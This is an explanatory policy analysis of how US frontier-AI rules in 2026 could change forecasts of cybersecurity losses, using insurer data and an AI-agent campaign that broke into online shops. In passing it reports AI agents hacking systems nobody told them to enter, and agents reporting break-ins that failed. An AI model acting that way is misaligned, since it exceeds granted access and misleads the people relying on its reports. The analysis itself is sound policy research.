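# How different rules for frontier AI would change forecasts of cybersecurity losses

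## How a policy scenario enters a forecast of cyber losses

Cyberattacks cause losses through theft, extortion and repairs, and nearly every organisation with a network also spends money on keeping attackers out. Large language models now affect all of these costs because they can find flaws in software and write code that exploits them. They also help defenders repair the flaws. *Who Pays?*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that large technology companies using Anthropic's Mythos model found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities within a month of the model's release.

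Governments and companies disagree about what rules should apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Any forecast of future cyber losses assumes something about those rules, even if the forecaster doesn't state it. Two forecasters who agree about the technology can still produce very different numbers if one expects developers to withhold models that are good at hacking and the other expects anyone to be able to download one. A policy regime is a set of rules described by whom it covers, what it requires, when it starts and how authorities enforce it. A conditional forecast estimates losses assuming a stated regime is in force. Few researchers have published such forecasts, so forecasters have to rely on explicit assumptions for most of the link between rules and losses.

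### The loss identity

Expected loss is the average yearly cost of attacks, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. It breaks down as follows:

**Expected yearly loss = the sum, over all attack types, of (attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × cost per success) + chance of a tail event × its cost**

The four factors in the sum come from ordinary risk analysis. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets them out for AI misuse, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies them to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. A tail event is a rare attack costly enough to dominate the average, such as a worm that destroys data worldwide. It could in principle be added to the sum as another attack type, but there is no useful record of attempts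 and success rates for such worms, so it is easier to guess the yearly probability directly.

A hypothetical example shows how a rare disaster can add as much to expected annual losses as routine attacks do. Suppose 200 ransomware groups each make 50 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. That gives 200 successful attacks and a loss of $200 million a year. Now add a worm that has a 2% chance of appearing in any year and would cost $10 billion. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) quotes that figure as the high-end estimate for the WannaCry worm. The hypothetical worm adds another $200 million to the average annual loss, although it causes no loss in 49 years out of 50. The average is therefore $400 million, twice the loss in a typical year.

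Because the factors multiply, AI uplift (the increase from attackers' use of AI) compounds. If AI lets each group make 20% more attempts and makes each attempt 10% more likely to succeed, losses go up by 32%. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* separates the number of attackers from the number of attempts because AI may draw new people into crime and may also let existing criminals work faster. Experts can judge these two effects more accurately one at a time.

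Separating these factors is even more useful for policy, since different rules act on different factors. Identity checks on accounts would mostly reduce the number of attackers. Limits on automated use would reduce attempts, refusals to write exploits would lower the chance of success, and quick reporting of incidents might lower the cost of each one. A rule can also make a factor worse. Anthropic at first let only about fifty organisations use Mythos, and CSIS objects that such restrictions leave most defenders without the tool. If attackers obtain an equivalent tool elsewhere, their chance of success against those defenders rises.

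Published estimates of AI uplift usually leave policy out. Murray and colleagues estimate each factor first for attackers with no useful AI and then for attackers with it, and call the difference marginal risk. For the second estimate, they assume that attackers have complete access to a model's dangerous abilities, either by getting round its safeguards or by using a modified open-weight model, whose public parameters let anyone run and alter it. This assumption is reasonable for measuring what the technology could do, but it leaves out any rule that would hinder attackers. A policy forecast has to add the effect of such rules.

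### Coverage, effectiveness and substitution

Estimating four factors for every attack type under every regime would take a great many guesses. A shortcut treats the AI-driven part of the loss as one lump and asks what fraction of it a rule removes:

**Share of AI-driven losses avoided = coverage × effectiveness × (1 − substitution)**

Coverage is the share of AI-driven losses that comes through models or companies the rule applies to. Effectiveness is the share of those covered losses that the rule prevents at first. Substitution is the share of the prevented losses that returns because attackers switch to models or tools outside the rule.

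If AI-driven losses are $100 and a rule has 60% coverage, 50% effectiveness and 40% substitution (all three percentages are invented), the rule covers $60 of the losses and blocks $30. Attackers who switch tools still cause $12 of that $30, so the rule reduces losses by $18, or 18%.

The share of AI-driven losses that a rule prevents is a product of fractions, so it cannot exceed the smallest of them. If a rule reaches only a fifth of those losses, perfect enforcement still leaves four fifths in place. High substitution, in which attackers switch to tools the rule does not cover, similarly reduces the effect of a rule that looks effective in its first month.

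Open-weight models can enter the formula in two places. Losses caused by criminals who were already using one before the rule began belong in coverage, because the rule never reached them, while losses caused by criminals who switch to one after a refusal belong in substitution. Counting the same criminal in both places makes the rule look less effective than it is.

The formula also leaves out harm to defenders and the cost of complying. Its result is a fraction of AI-driven losses only, so if AI accounts for a sixth of all losses, avoiding 18% of the AI-driven part lowers the total by 3%. Tail events probably need their own values for the three numbers. A state building a destructive worm has more ways around an American company's account checks than a small fraud ring has, so coverage is likely lower and substitution higher.

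### The current level of losses

Turning percentages into dollars requires a baseline, and published baselines range from tens of billions of dollars a year to tens of trillions. Lukosiute and colleagues, at the non-profit research organisation GovAI, reviewed 27 estimates in March 2026 and then built their own. They put worldwide losses at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Only seven of the 27 figures came directly from their sources. The researchers inferred the other 20 from other people's data, using assumptions they call uncertain. Their report had no formal peer review.

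The largest estimates in the review came from the RAND Corporation in 2018, and the loss identity makes it easy to see why nobody should use them as yearly losses. Two of RAND's three models contain no probability that an attack takes place. They add up what attackers could destroy, and one of them treats every asset as exposed, cornfields included. The third model takes about 900 recorded incidents, which are mostly severe ones, and applies their losses to entire industries. It arrives at $22.5 trillion, or some 22% of world output. (RAND's authors did not set out to measure actual yearly losses.)

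GovAI's own figure has three components.

| Component | Yearly amount | Starting data | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct losses of individuals | about $200 billion | Survey of about 10,000 American adults in 2020 | What share of cybercrime the survey's six crime types make up |
| Direct and response costs of businesses | about $200 billion | UK government survey of 2,180 businesses in 2025 | How a year's total compares with the single worst incident |
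| Added defence spending | about $100 billion | Market researchers' totals for cybersecurity spending in 2024 | Assumption that half of the spending pays for incident response |

For businesses, the researchers began with the 43% of British firms that had suffered a breach or attack in the past year. Of these, 16% reported a harmful outcome, and their worst incident cost them £8,260 on average. Spread over all firms, that is about $726 each. They multiplied this by 3 to allow for incidents other than the worst, by 1.4 million firms, by 1.8 to include the public sector, and by 32 to scale from Britain to the world.

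The researchers say the multiplier of 3 is a guess. Answers to the same survey imply about twenty attacks a year for an affected firm, so the multiplier could be anywhere from 1 to 20. Those extremes give a business component of roughly $60 billion or nearly $1.2 trillion. The researchers lean towards the low end because the worst incident probably causes much of a year's damage, which seems right. But the survey's cost data came from fewer than 80 large firms, and including or excluding one very large employer could change the average a good deal.

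The figure for individuals is no more certain. The six crimes in the American survey cost the average adult about $49 a year. To scale this up, the researchers assumed that those six make up 30% of all cybercrime against individuals, though they noted that the share had dropped to 14% in the FBI's complaint data by 2024. The same calculation with 14% gives about $440 billion.

Another problem for a forecaster interested in intrusions is that much of this total is fraud. Bank and card fraud accounts for $38 of the $49. The researchers include fraud deliberately, because stolen data often reaches fraudsters and police forces worry about AI-assisted scams. But a rule aimed at models that break into computers would have little or no effect on romance scams, so it makes sense either to start from the business component or to give fraud its own, lower coverage figure.

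The estimate also leaves out revenue lost while systems are down, stolen intellectual property, damaged reputations, declining trust in online services, harm to national security and the distress of victims. It cannot include intrusions that nobody has discovered. In the Volt Typhoon campaign, Chinese state hackers kept access to some networks for up to five years before anyone noticed.

Against a baseline of $500 billion, an extra $100 billion of damage increases losses by 20%, an extra $10 billion by 2%, and an extra $1 billion by 0.2%. Companies and legislators have used similar amounts to mark severe harm. OpenAI's safety framework refers to hundreds of billions of dollars, while the developer xAI and California's AI law SB 53 use $1 billion. The percentages depend on how accurate the baseline is. If true losses are $100 billion, another $100 billion doubles them, and if they are $1 trillion,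 it adds 10%.

None of these increases would be visible in the totals, because the 90% interval is $900 billion wide, nine times the largest increase. Measuring the trend instead of the level would help only if surveys erred by the same factor each year. They don't, because most victims never report, definitions of cybercrime shift, and the mix of crimes can change quickly, as the fall from 30% to 14% suggests. Even a clear rise of 20% would leave open whether AI had caused it, or whether defenders' use of AI had offset a larger one. Lukosiute and colleagues suggest watching other signs instead, such as AI-generated code in malware, talk of AI tools on criminal forums and changes in the workforce of fraud operations, with a standing panel of experts to weigh them.

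Suppose AI adds $100 billion a year to cyber losses worldwide, and a rule avoids 18% of that. The rule would save $18 billion a year, but nobody could confirm the saving from the world total.

### Costs to society and payments between parties

GovAI's baseline counts stolen or extorted money as a loss. It is a loss to the victim, but less clearly a loss to society as a whole, because someone else now has the money. Economists call this a transfer. The hours engineers spend rebuilding a network, by contrast, are a loss to society too.

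The reported cost of a breach can combine different kinds of spending, as it did for Equifax, an American credit bureau. According to CSIS, its data breach led to $221.5 million in short-term costs, between $575 million and $700 million in legal settlements, and at least $1 billion in court-ordered security improvements. The settlements moved money from Equifax to other parties. The short-term costs presumably paid mostly for real work. The security spending also used real resources, but it bought protection against later attacks, so a forecaster who counts it as a loss should also count the attacks it prevents.

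Adding up what each party pays after a cyberattack counts some losses twice. For example, a hospital might pay a $4 million ransom and spend $6 million on recovery, then receive $5 million from its insurer and $3 million from a software supplier to settle a lawsuit. These payments add up to $18 million, but the combined loss is $10 million: $2 million for the hospital, $5 million for the insurer and $3 million for the supplier. Counting the ransom as a gain to the criminals would reduce the total to the $6 million spent on recovery. Most people would not want to count that gain, and a policy forecast doesn't have to. But the forecast does need to report theft and ransom separately from resources used up, and leave out payments among victims, insurers, suppliers and the state.

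Separating victims' losses from society's losses matters most for fines and liability. A law that makes an AI developer pay for an intrusion reduces the victim's loss once a court orders payment, but it reduces society's loss only if the prospect of paying leads someone to prevent attacks. GovAI's baseline already includes some transfers, because its definition of response costs covers fines and compensation.

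A firm's loss can also be larger or smaller than the economy's. A shop whose website is down may lose sales to a competitor, so the economy loses much less than the shop does. A shipping company's outage may halt work at hundreds of its customers, so the economy loses more than the company does.

### Turning "strict regulation" into a question

Experts asked to forecast losses "under strict regulation" may each assume different rules. One might assume a licence for every large model, and another a duty to report incidents. Their disagreement about the numbers would then be weak evidence about cyber risk. A usable definition of a scenario specifies six things, which are listed below with an invented example in the right-hand column.

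| Element | What "strict regulation" leaves open | A definition that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | All AI companies, or a few? | Any developer offering a model in the United States that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train |
| Duty | Testing, refusing, reporting, paying? | An outside audit of intrusion ability before release, and no general release of a model that fails it |
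| Trigger | What brings the duty into play? | The model completes, without human help, a test intrusion into a simulated company network |
| Start date | Passed, signed or in force? | In force on 1 July 2027, with no court order suspending it |
| Enforcement | Who checks, and what happens on a breach? | A federal agency can block release and fine a developer up to 5% of yearly revenue |
| Open-weight models | Exempt, covered, or forgotten? | Publishing the parameters counts as general release |

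The last row can determine the forecast. If the rule exempts open-weight models, coverage falls and substitution rises, and both reduce the avoided share. Even a rule that covers these models cannot recall parameters people have already downloaded, so the forecaster also has to state which open-weight models were available before the start date.

The loss must be defined as precisely as the rule, so that the forecast question can be settled. For example, a question might ask what total loss from ransomware and data breaches the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center will publish for 2028 if this statute is in force throughout that year. A second question asks for the same figure if no federal law of that kind is in force, with state laws and company policies as they stood on 1 July 2027. Without this baseline, calling the statute "strict" has no definite meaning. Both questions also need a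 clause for unclear cases, such as one that voids them if Congress repeals the statute halfway through the year.

The FBI publishes its figure every year, but the figure leaves out many losses. The centre recorded $16.6 billion of losses of all kinds in 2024, mostly from American victims, and its former head thought in 2016 that only 10% to 12% of victims filed a complaint. Its ransomware losses also exclude the cost of recovery. GovAI's measure is much closer to what a legislator would want to know, but it requires so many judgments that two honest people could resolve the same question differently. A sensible compromise is to forecast the narrow FBI figure and state separately how to scale it up to the full loss.

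### Why a conditional forecast is not the effect of a rule

Even if all the terms are defined and well-informed forecasters expect higher losses with strict rules than without them, the rules may not do any harm.

Suppose the world is equally likely to turn out dangerous or calm. Strict rules cut losses by 20% in either case, but legislators are much more likely to adopt them when the world is dangerous.

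| | Dangerous world | Calm world |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 50% | 50% |
| Loss under light rules | 100 | 40 |
| Loss under strict rules | 80 | 32 |
| Chance that strict rules are adopted | 80% | 20% |

If a forecaster learns only that strict rules have been adopted, the dangerous world becomes 80% likely, and expected loss is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 32 = 70.4. If the forecaster instead learns only that light rules have been adopted, the calm world becomes 80% likely, and expected loss is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 40 = 52. Expected loss is therefore 18.4 higher under strict rules, even though strict rules reduce losses in both worlds.

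To find the effect of the rules, a forecaster has to hold the odds of danger at 50% and change only the rules. Expected losses are then 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 32 = 56 with strict rules everywhere and 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70 with light rules everywhere, so strict rules reduce expected losses by 14. The conditional forecasts of 70.4 and 52 are also correct, but they are the losses to expect after learning which law passed, and a legislator wants to know how passing it would change losses.

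Statisticians write the probability of A having observed B as P(A|B), and the probability of A if someone brings B about as P(A|do(B)). The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight (2022) explains the difference with a climate treaty in *Prediction market does not imply causation*. Bettors might think emissions are more likely to rise if the treaty becomes law, possibly because rising emissions frighten voters into demanding a treaty. Similarly, a year of severe cyberattacks could lead to a law, which would then appear in the data alongside severe losses.

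The rule and the losses can also share a cause, as they do in the example of the dangerous world. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* works through an earlier case in which whether Kim Jong-un still led North Korea affected both Hillary Clinton's chance of election and the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States. Sometimes the shared cause is something the decision-makers know. Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, cites a 2013 warning by the economist Robin Hanson that a decision can reveal information outsiders lack. If a government suddenly required licences for frontier models, forecasters would reasonably suspect that officials had seen something alarming, and would raise their loss estimates for that reason alone.

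Hanson rejects the broader criticism. In his reply to Dynomight, he argues that prices in a conditional betting market settle on the estimate that earns traders the most money, and that a decision-maker should use the same estimate. Dynomight answers that no one has stated the assumptions under which such prices would equal the causal quantity. Part of their disagreement concerns markets whose prices decide what happens. Surveys of experts about AI law are very different from such markets, since Congress will react to intrusions, lobbying and secret briefings whatever the survey results are, and Dynomight's objection seems hard to answer for these surveys.

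Choosing the rule at random would remove the problem, and Dynomight points out that doing so in one case out of twenty would be enough to give bettors a reason to forecast the rule's own effect. No country will choose its AI law at random, but a developer could randomly select which vetted security firms receive a new model first. A vote that narrowly passes or fails is close to a random draw, though close votes are rare and may have consequences of their own. Careful timing also helps. If the question concerns a law in force by July 2027 and losses during 2028, the losses cannot have caused the law, although a more dangerous world could still have caused both.

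The most practical approach for a survey is to ask for all four losses in the table, then use the same weights for the two worlds under each regime. The survey must therefore describe the worlds by facts settled before the rule begins, such as the number of intrusions in the previous year or how well the best open-weight model performs at hacking on the start date. Intrusions after the start date are unsuitable because the rule is supposed to work by reducing them, so holding them fixed would exclude most of its effect.

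## Voluntary rules in the United States and the attacks of autumn 2026

In late 2026 the United States had no federal law that made developers test frontier models for hacking ability or keep dangerous ones off the market. It had an executive order, which President Trump signed on 2 June, and an accord, which he and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September. Developers can decline to take part in either, so the two documents make a convenient lighter-touch case for a forecaster. (Some states had binding laws by then, including California's SB 53, and a forecast for this regime should assume that those stay in force.)

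### What the order and the accord ask of developers

The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave federal agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the test to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer who joins the framework can ask for that decision, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help officials choose the "trusted partners" who receive it next.

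The 30-day period comes before the model's release to those partners, though some press accounts, including Newsday (2026), describe it as coming before public release. If the government gets the model before the partners do, a longer government period delays defenders as well as criminals. According to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14.

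A commentary in The National Law Review wrongly calls the 30-day access a requirement, since the order expressly gives no authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. The commentary also reports that developers previewed new models to a few users in June and July and then had to withdraw them for national security reasons. The order doesn't empower officials to force a withdrawal, so if the report is accurate, they have some influence over developers beyond what the order gives them. A forecaster who treats the regime as purely optional would then slightly underestimate that influence.

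The order's binding duties fall on federal agencies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency must help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Treasury must set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. The Attorney General must prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. But a hospital that receives no help has no remedy, because the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government.

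The September accord is voluntary too, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the accord's wording. Each company promises internal controls on its models, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses them, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government appoints no common auditor and that there is no single testing method. Two companies could therefore both keep their promises even if their audits differed greatly in quality.

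One commitment is that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This wording fits a model that breaks into a computer when nobody told it to, as OpenAI's agents did at the software company Hugging Face in July, but it fits less well when a criminal tells a model to break in. The companies also promise to monitor their models' cybersecurity capabilities, which might lead them to look for criminal customers, but the four layers include no explicit duty to refuse or report them.

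| Element | June order | September accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers who choose to take part | Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI |
| Duty | Up to 30 days of government access before release to trusted partners | Internal controls, a checking team, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| Trigger | The NSA designates the model after a classified test | The company trains or deploys a frontier model |
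| Start date | Framework due by 1 August 2026 | Signed on 29 September 2026, with no deadline for each layer |
| Enforcement | None against developers | None |
| Open-weight models | No separate rule | No separate rule |

Older laws still apply to companies that take part. If a company tells investors about audits it never held, shareholders can sue, and suits over AI are becoming more common. According to IT-Online's summary of a report by the insurer Allianz Commercial, there were 22 AI-related securities class actions in the United States in 2026 up to August, against 16 in all of 2025. These suits concern misleading statements, though, so a company that says little about its audits risks much less.

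### How far companies keep voluntary commitments

The best evidence comes from eight commitments that the Biden White House began collecting from AI companies in 2023, on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Sixteen companies eventually signed. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company met each one. The average score was 53%, and scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI.

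Four of the companies in the September accord (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) were among the six highest scorers, each with at least 60%. Nvidia scored lower, and xAI had not signed the earlier commitments. Companies did worst on the commitment to secure model weights, the parameters that a thief would need to run a model without its safeguards. They averaged 17%, and 11 of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

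A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to publish how it guards its weights. So the scores probably understate what companies do. But a company gets full marks for testing it would have done without any promise, and the yes-or-no scoring leaves out how well it tested. The 53% is therefore a rough guide to disclosure and does not measure how effective a rule is.

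Suppose the accord's signatories carry out 70% of what they promised, which seems a fair guess for companies that mostly scored between 60% and 83% last time. Suppose also that their models account for 60% of AI-driven losses, that the promised measures would block 20% of those losses if fully carried out, and that substitution brings back half of the blocked losses. These last three numbers are invented. Effectiveness is then 70% × 20% = 14%, and the accord would avoid 60% × 14% × 50% = 4.2% of AI-driven losses.

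Perfect compliance would raise that only to 6%, while doubling the measures' effect when companies follow them, from 20% to 40%, would raise it to 8.4%. Forecasters who debate whether companies will keep their word may therefore be focusing on the less important number. The number of intrusions that an audit or a monitoring team prevents matters more, and the compliance scores don't measure it.

Compliance with the June order is even harder to judge because the framework is confidential, so outsiders can't see the terms that developers accept. That would also make a forecast question about participation hard to settle. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, urged Trump to publish the framework.

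### What insurers and brokers counted

The insurance broker Marsh recorded the sharpest increase. Its clients notified it of 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October, up from 48 in the last two weeks of May, CNA reported on 17 November. Meredith Schnur, who leads Marsh's cyber practice in the United States and Canada, said the firm could attribute "a significant number" of the incidents to AI. She also blamed companies that take longer to contain attacks.

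If the incidents were independent, chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, and the 95% interval for the true increase would run from about 1.6 to 3.1 times. But one flaw in a popular product can affect dozens of clients in the same week, so the real interval is wider. The comparison also depends on how many clients Marsh had in each period and why it chose those fortnights. Some companies may also have found and reported old intrusions because they went looking after news of a large AI hacking campaign broke on 19 October.

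The May fortnight ended just before Trump signed the order, but we can't measure the order's effect by comparing the May and October counts, because nobody knows what the October count would have been under other rules.

Data from the cyber insurer Coalition look much calmer. Woods (2026), in *AI Is Changing Cybercrime*, reports that the overall frequency of Coalition's claims was fairly stable from 2022 through 2025. The exception was business email compromise, in which an attacker gets into an email inbox, often to redirect a payment. These claims rose 30% in late 2025 and were still rising in 2026. Woods attributes part of the increase to AI that automates work criminals used to do by hand, such as writing messages and searching a stolen inbox for something valuable.

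A 30% rise in one type of claim can easily go unnoticed in a yearly total. Suppose email compromise makes up 30% of claims (an invented share). A 30% rise in those claims would add 9% to all claims while it lasted, but only about 2% to the year's total if it were limited to the final quarter of 2025. Ordinary variation in other claims would hide an increase that small.

The difference in dates explains most of the apparent conflict with Marsh. Coalition's stable period ended in December 2025, five months before Marsh's first fortnight, so both could be right if attacks picked up during 2026. The two firms also count different events. A client can notify its broker of an incident that never becomes a claim, perhaps because it cost less than the deductible (the part of a loss that the client pays itself). Marsh generally serves larger companies than Coalition does, and larger companies have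 more systems to attack and more staff to notice an attack. It remains unclear how much of the increase came from AI. Marsh offers the opinion of one executive, and Coalition has a pattern across types of crime that is consistent with the use of AI but could have other causes.

In the Allianz report, according to IT-Online, AI does not rank among the top 20 causes of loss in commercial insurers' claims data, although businesses rank it second among the risks they worry about. AI's low rank in the claims data is mostly due to how insurers file claims. An insurer that pays for a ransomware attack records a cyber loss whether or not the attacker used AI, and the victim often cannot tell. Hinton (2026), in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, adds that most insurers aren't yet set up to track AI's part in a claim.

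Allianz now sorts AI losses into four groups, and only one, "AI-accelerated loss", covers criminals who use AI. The other three include bad advice from a chatbot, lawsuits over exaggerated claims about AI, and warehouses that stop working because forecasting software is down. Even an accurate ranking of AI losses would mix intrusions with largely unrelated losses. AI's absence from the top 20 is very weak evidence that attackers get little help from it.

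Police data have a similar gap. Hinton quotes an FBI figure of $893 million for Americans' losses from AI-related cybercrime in 2025. That is about 5% of all losses in the FBI's 2024 complaint data, but it presumably includes only cases in which somebody recognised the AI. Hinton also cites the security company CrowdStrike, which reported an 89% increase in attacks by adversaries who use AI. This count rises when existing criminals adopt AI, even if they attack no more often.

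None of these sources shows whether average costs rose along with the number of incidents. Allianz found that a ransomware attack that reaches data theft and encryption can cost 1,000 times as much as one the victim contains early. If, for example, 2 of Marsh's 48 incidents in May were such attacks and cost 1,000 units each, while the other 46 cost 1 unit each, the total would be 2,046. If October also had 2 such attacks among its 105 incidents, the total would be 2,103, so losses would have risen about 3% while incidents more than doubled. If the number of such attacks had instead risen in proportion to incidents, losses would have more than doubled too. Schnur's remark about slower containment is worrying because slow containment lets small incidents become large ones.

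CNA's report also includes forecasts of insurance premiums, which are modest by comparison. The research firm GlobalData expects global cyber premiums to grow 6.9% in 2026, to $16.6 billion, and 10% in 2027. This is weak evidence that insurers don't think their losses have doubled permanently, because premiums also depend on how many companies buy cover. The evidence on attacks is thin, but a forecaster who needs a number might assume that incidents were 50% more frequent in autumn 2026 than in spring, with a plausible range from no change to a 120% increase, and leave average severity unchanged until cost data are available.

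Norway saw an increase as well. European Pravda's *Норвегія заявила про високий рівень кіберризиків для національної безпеки* (2026) reports that, according to the Norwegian security authority, successful attacks on the country's organisations tripled in six months. World Journal's *挪威遭駭得逞次數一年增至3倍 當局示警AI助攻* gives the same increase over a year. European Pravda adds that the authority had not recorded any offensive use of AI in Norway. Pro-Russian hackers had claimed an attack on Norwegian government services in August, so politics may explain part of the rise. Norwegians and Americans face many of the same attackers and can buy the same models, so Norway is a poor control group for American policy. Still, the rise in Norway makes it less likely that the American increase had a cause specific to the United States.

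### The campaign against 1,200 websites

The best-documented campaign of the autumn began on 25 September, when a Chinese-speaking hacker started using AI agents (programs that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision) to attack online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. By the middle of October, the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and had reportedly succeeded at more than 100. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found the campaign because the attackers had left their control panels open to the internet. He gave his report to Reuters before its publication on 19 October, and The Business Times carried the Reuters account as *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100*.

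Fagerland estimated that the AI use cost about $5,000, or $50 for each successful break-in. *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026) also cites his report for an average cost of about $5 per task, including failures, and a success rate of around 10% across the groups he studied. Dividing $5 by 10% also gives $50, but this is a weak check because both calculations probably use the same guess about the amount of AI use. NorForge had no billing records. Its estimate also leaves out every cost of the attack other than AI, as Báo Gia Lai's *Tin tặc dùng AI xâm nhập website* explains.

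The number of victims is uncertain. Reuters identified several by reviewing the hacker's activity. The farm equipment maker Deere said it had dealt with the incident and had no indication that anyone reached sensitive information. The appliance maker SharkNinja said the hack affected a separate site with product support information. The engine maker Cummins was investigating a report about a supplier's website. Two smaller businesses confirmed break-ins, and the other victims did not reply. The total therefore depends heavily on the attacker's own records, which may be wrong because an AI agent can report that it succeeded when it failed.

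Even with these doubts, the campaign is useful for forecasting how often attacks will happen. A criminal has a reason to attack a site if the expected gain from a break-in exceeds the cost of an attempt divided by the chance of success, which was $50 in this campaign. Successful attacks took about 23 hours on average. If a human hacker needed the same time and valued each hour at $30 (an invented wage), the labour alone would cost $690, even with no failures. Shops worth between $50 and $690 to a criminal have therefore become worth attacking, and there are a great many small shops. But the criminal still has to turn access into money, and that work could become the new limit on how many sites one person can exploit.

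The same arithmetic limits what some rules could achieve. A safeguard that cut the agents' success rate from 10% to 5% would halve the number of break-ins from a given number of attempts. It would also raise the cost of each success, but only to $100, which would deter hardly anyone. A forecaster should therefore expect such a safeguard to lower the success rate but leave the number of attackers about the same.

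The agents got into the sites that were easiest for them to enter, and later attempts would meet a larger share of well-defended ones, so the result doesn't imply that $1 million buys 20,000 break-ins. It is also impossible to tell from one campaign how many others there are. Fagerland found about two dozen installations of the same software in malicious use, but only ones whose owners had carelessly left them exposed. Realtid's *Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag* mentions a similar campaign that Gambit Security had reported a month earlier, against up to 100 companies in five days.

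A hundred break-ins is also a small number compared with ordinary cybercrime. The British survey behind GovAI's baseline implies that some 96,000 businesses in Britain suffer a harmful attack each year (43% of 1.4 million firms, times 16%). The AI uplift is smaller than the campaign's total, because criminals could already attack websites in bulk with ordinary automated tools and would have broken into some of these shops anyway.

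The $50 is the attacker's expense for each break-in, while a victim's loss depends on what was on the site and what the attacker did next. Reuters could not establish whether the hacker stole any data. Fagerland thought the hacker aimed to gain a lasting foothold in the shops and their payment systems for later use, in which case much of the damage may not have happened yet. If 100 victims each spent $5,000 on cleaning up, for example, their losses would total $500,000. If one of them also lost customers' card details and suffered a further $5 million of damage, the total would be $5.5 million, with the same number of break-ins and the same expense for the attacker.

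### The case for lighter rules, and the replies

Trump had postponed an earlier signing ceremony because he feared that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to Newsday. Supporters of lighter rules can also argue that speed improves security, because defenders can't use a model while it waits for approval. But an earlier release reduces losses only if defenders gain more from the model than attackers do. Suppose general release of a model would let defenders prevent $10 billion of losses a year and let attackers cause $12 billion. Releasing it 60 days sooner, the difference between the May draft and the signed order, would then prevent $1.6 billion of losses and cause $2.0 billion, increasing losses overall. If the two annual figures were swapped, the earlier release would reduce losses overall.

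The argument is stronger for the trusted-partner stage, when only vetted users are supposed to have the model. Starting that stage earlier helps defenders even if general release later favors attackers, as long as no partner leaks the model.

Early access for defenders is probably the best argument for the June order. According to Realtid, Fagerland recommends that companies run agents like the attackers' against their own systems. Allianz's claims analysis found materially lower breach costs among organisations that use AI to prevent and detect attacks, although these organisations may also have better security teams, which would lower their costs anyway. But many of the October victims were online shops, and the order's examples of who should get help are hospitals, banks and utilities. A mandatory regime could also give defenders early access, and the benefits of access are a reason to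 write it into the law. They are an argument against strict rules only if those rules would delay access.

Lighter rules cost companies less. Wang and colleagues note that voluntary measures also let companies try different approaches and pursue goals other than avoiding legal risk. The saving may not be large compared with the losses at stake. If AI adds $100 billion a year to cyber losses, as in the earlier illustration, a rule that costs developers $200 million a year would break even by preventing 0.2% of those losses. Delay and lost access for defenders could cost far more than paperwork, so they are stronger arguments against strict rules.

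Critics object mainly that companies can't be trusted to check themselves. In *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), an Associated Press report published by CityNews, Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute argues that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. Her institute wants audits for every frontier developer. Even with better auditors, the developers who most need a voluntary audit can decline it. Amazon and Microsoft made the 2023 commitments but are not among the six companies in the accord. The signatories concede that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

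The October campaign gives some support to both sides. Records that NorForge examined point to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, running with an inexpensive model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* cautions that it is very difficult to determine whether this combination was used. If it was, a strict American rule on releasing new frontier models would not have affected the model in this campaign, and its coverage of similar attacks would be close to zero. That favours lighter rules, since strict ones would impose costs and prevent little. In favour of strict rules, the tool came from an American company, which could in principle look for criminal use, and cheap models tend to acquire abilities that only frontier models had a year or so before. Holding back the newest models might give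 defenders time to repair flaws before cheap models can find them. The value of that time depends on how quickly companies install the repairs, and small online shops are unlikely to be quick.

By 4 December, according to the Associated Press, several federal bills were circulating, but lawmakers had no clear consensus on what a final law should contain. Democrats were due to take control of Congress in the new year, and Trump remained hostile to anything that might slow the industry. A forecast of losses for 2027 can reasonably treat voluntary rules as the most likely regime and assign a separate probability to a binding law replacing them partway through the year.

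## Three release policies tested in a survey on computer worms

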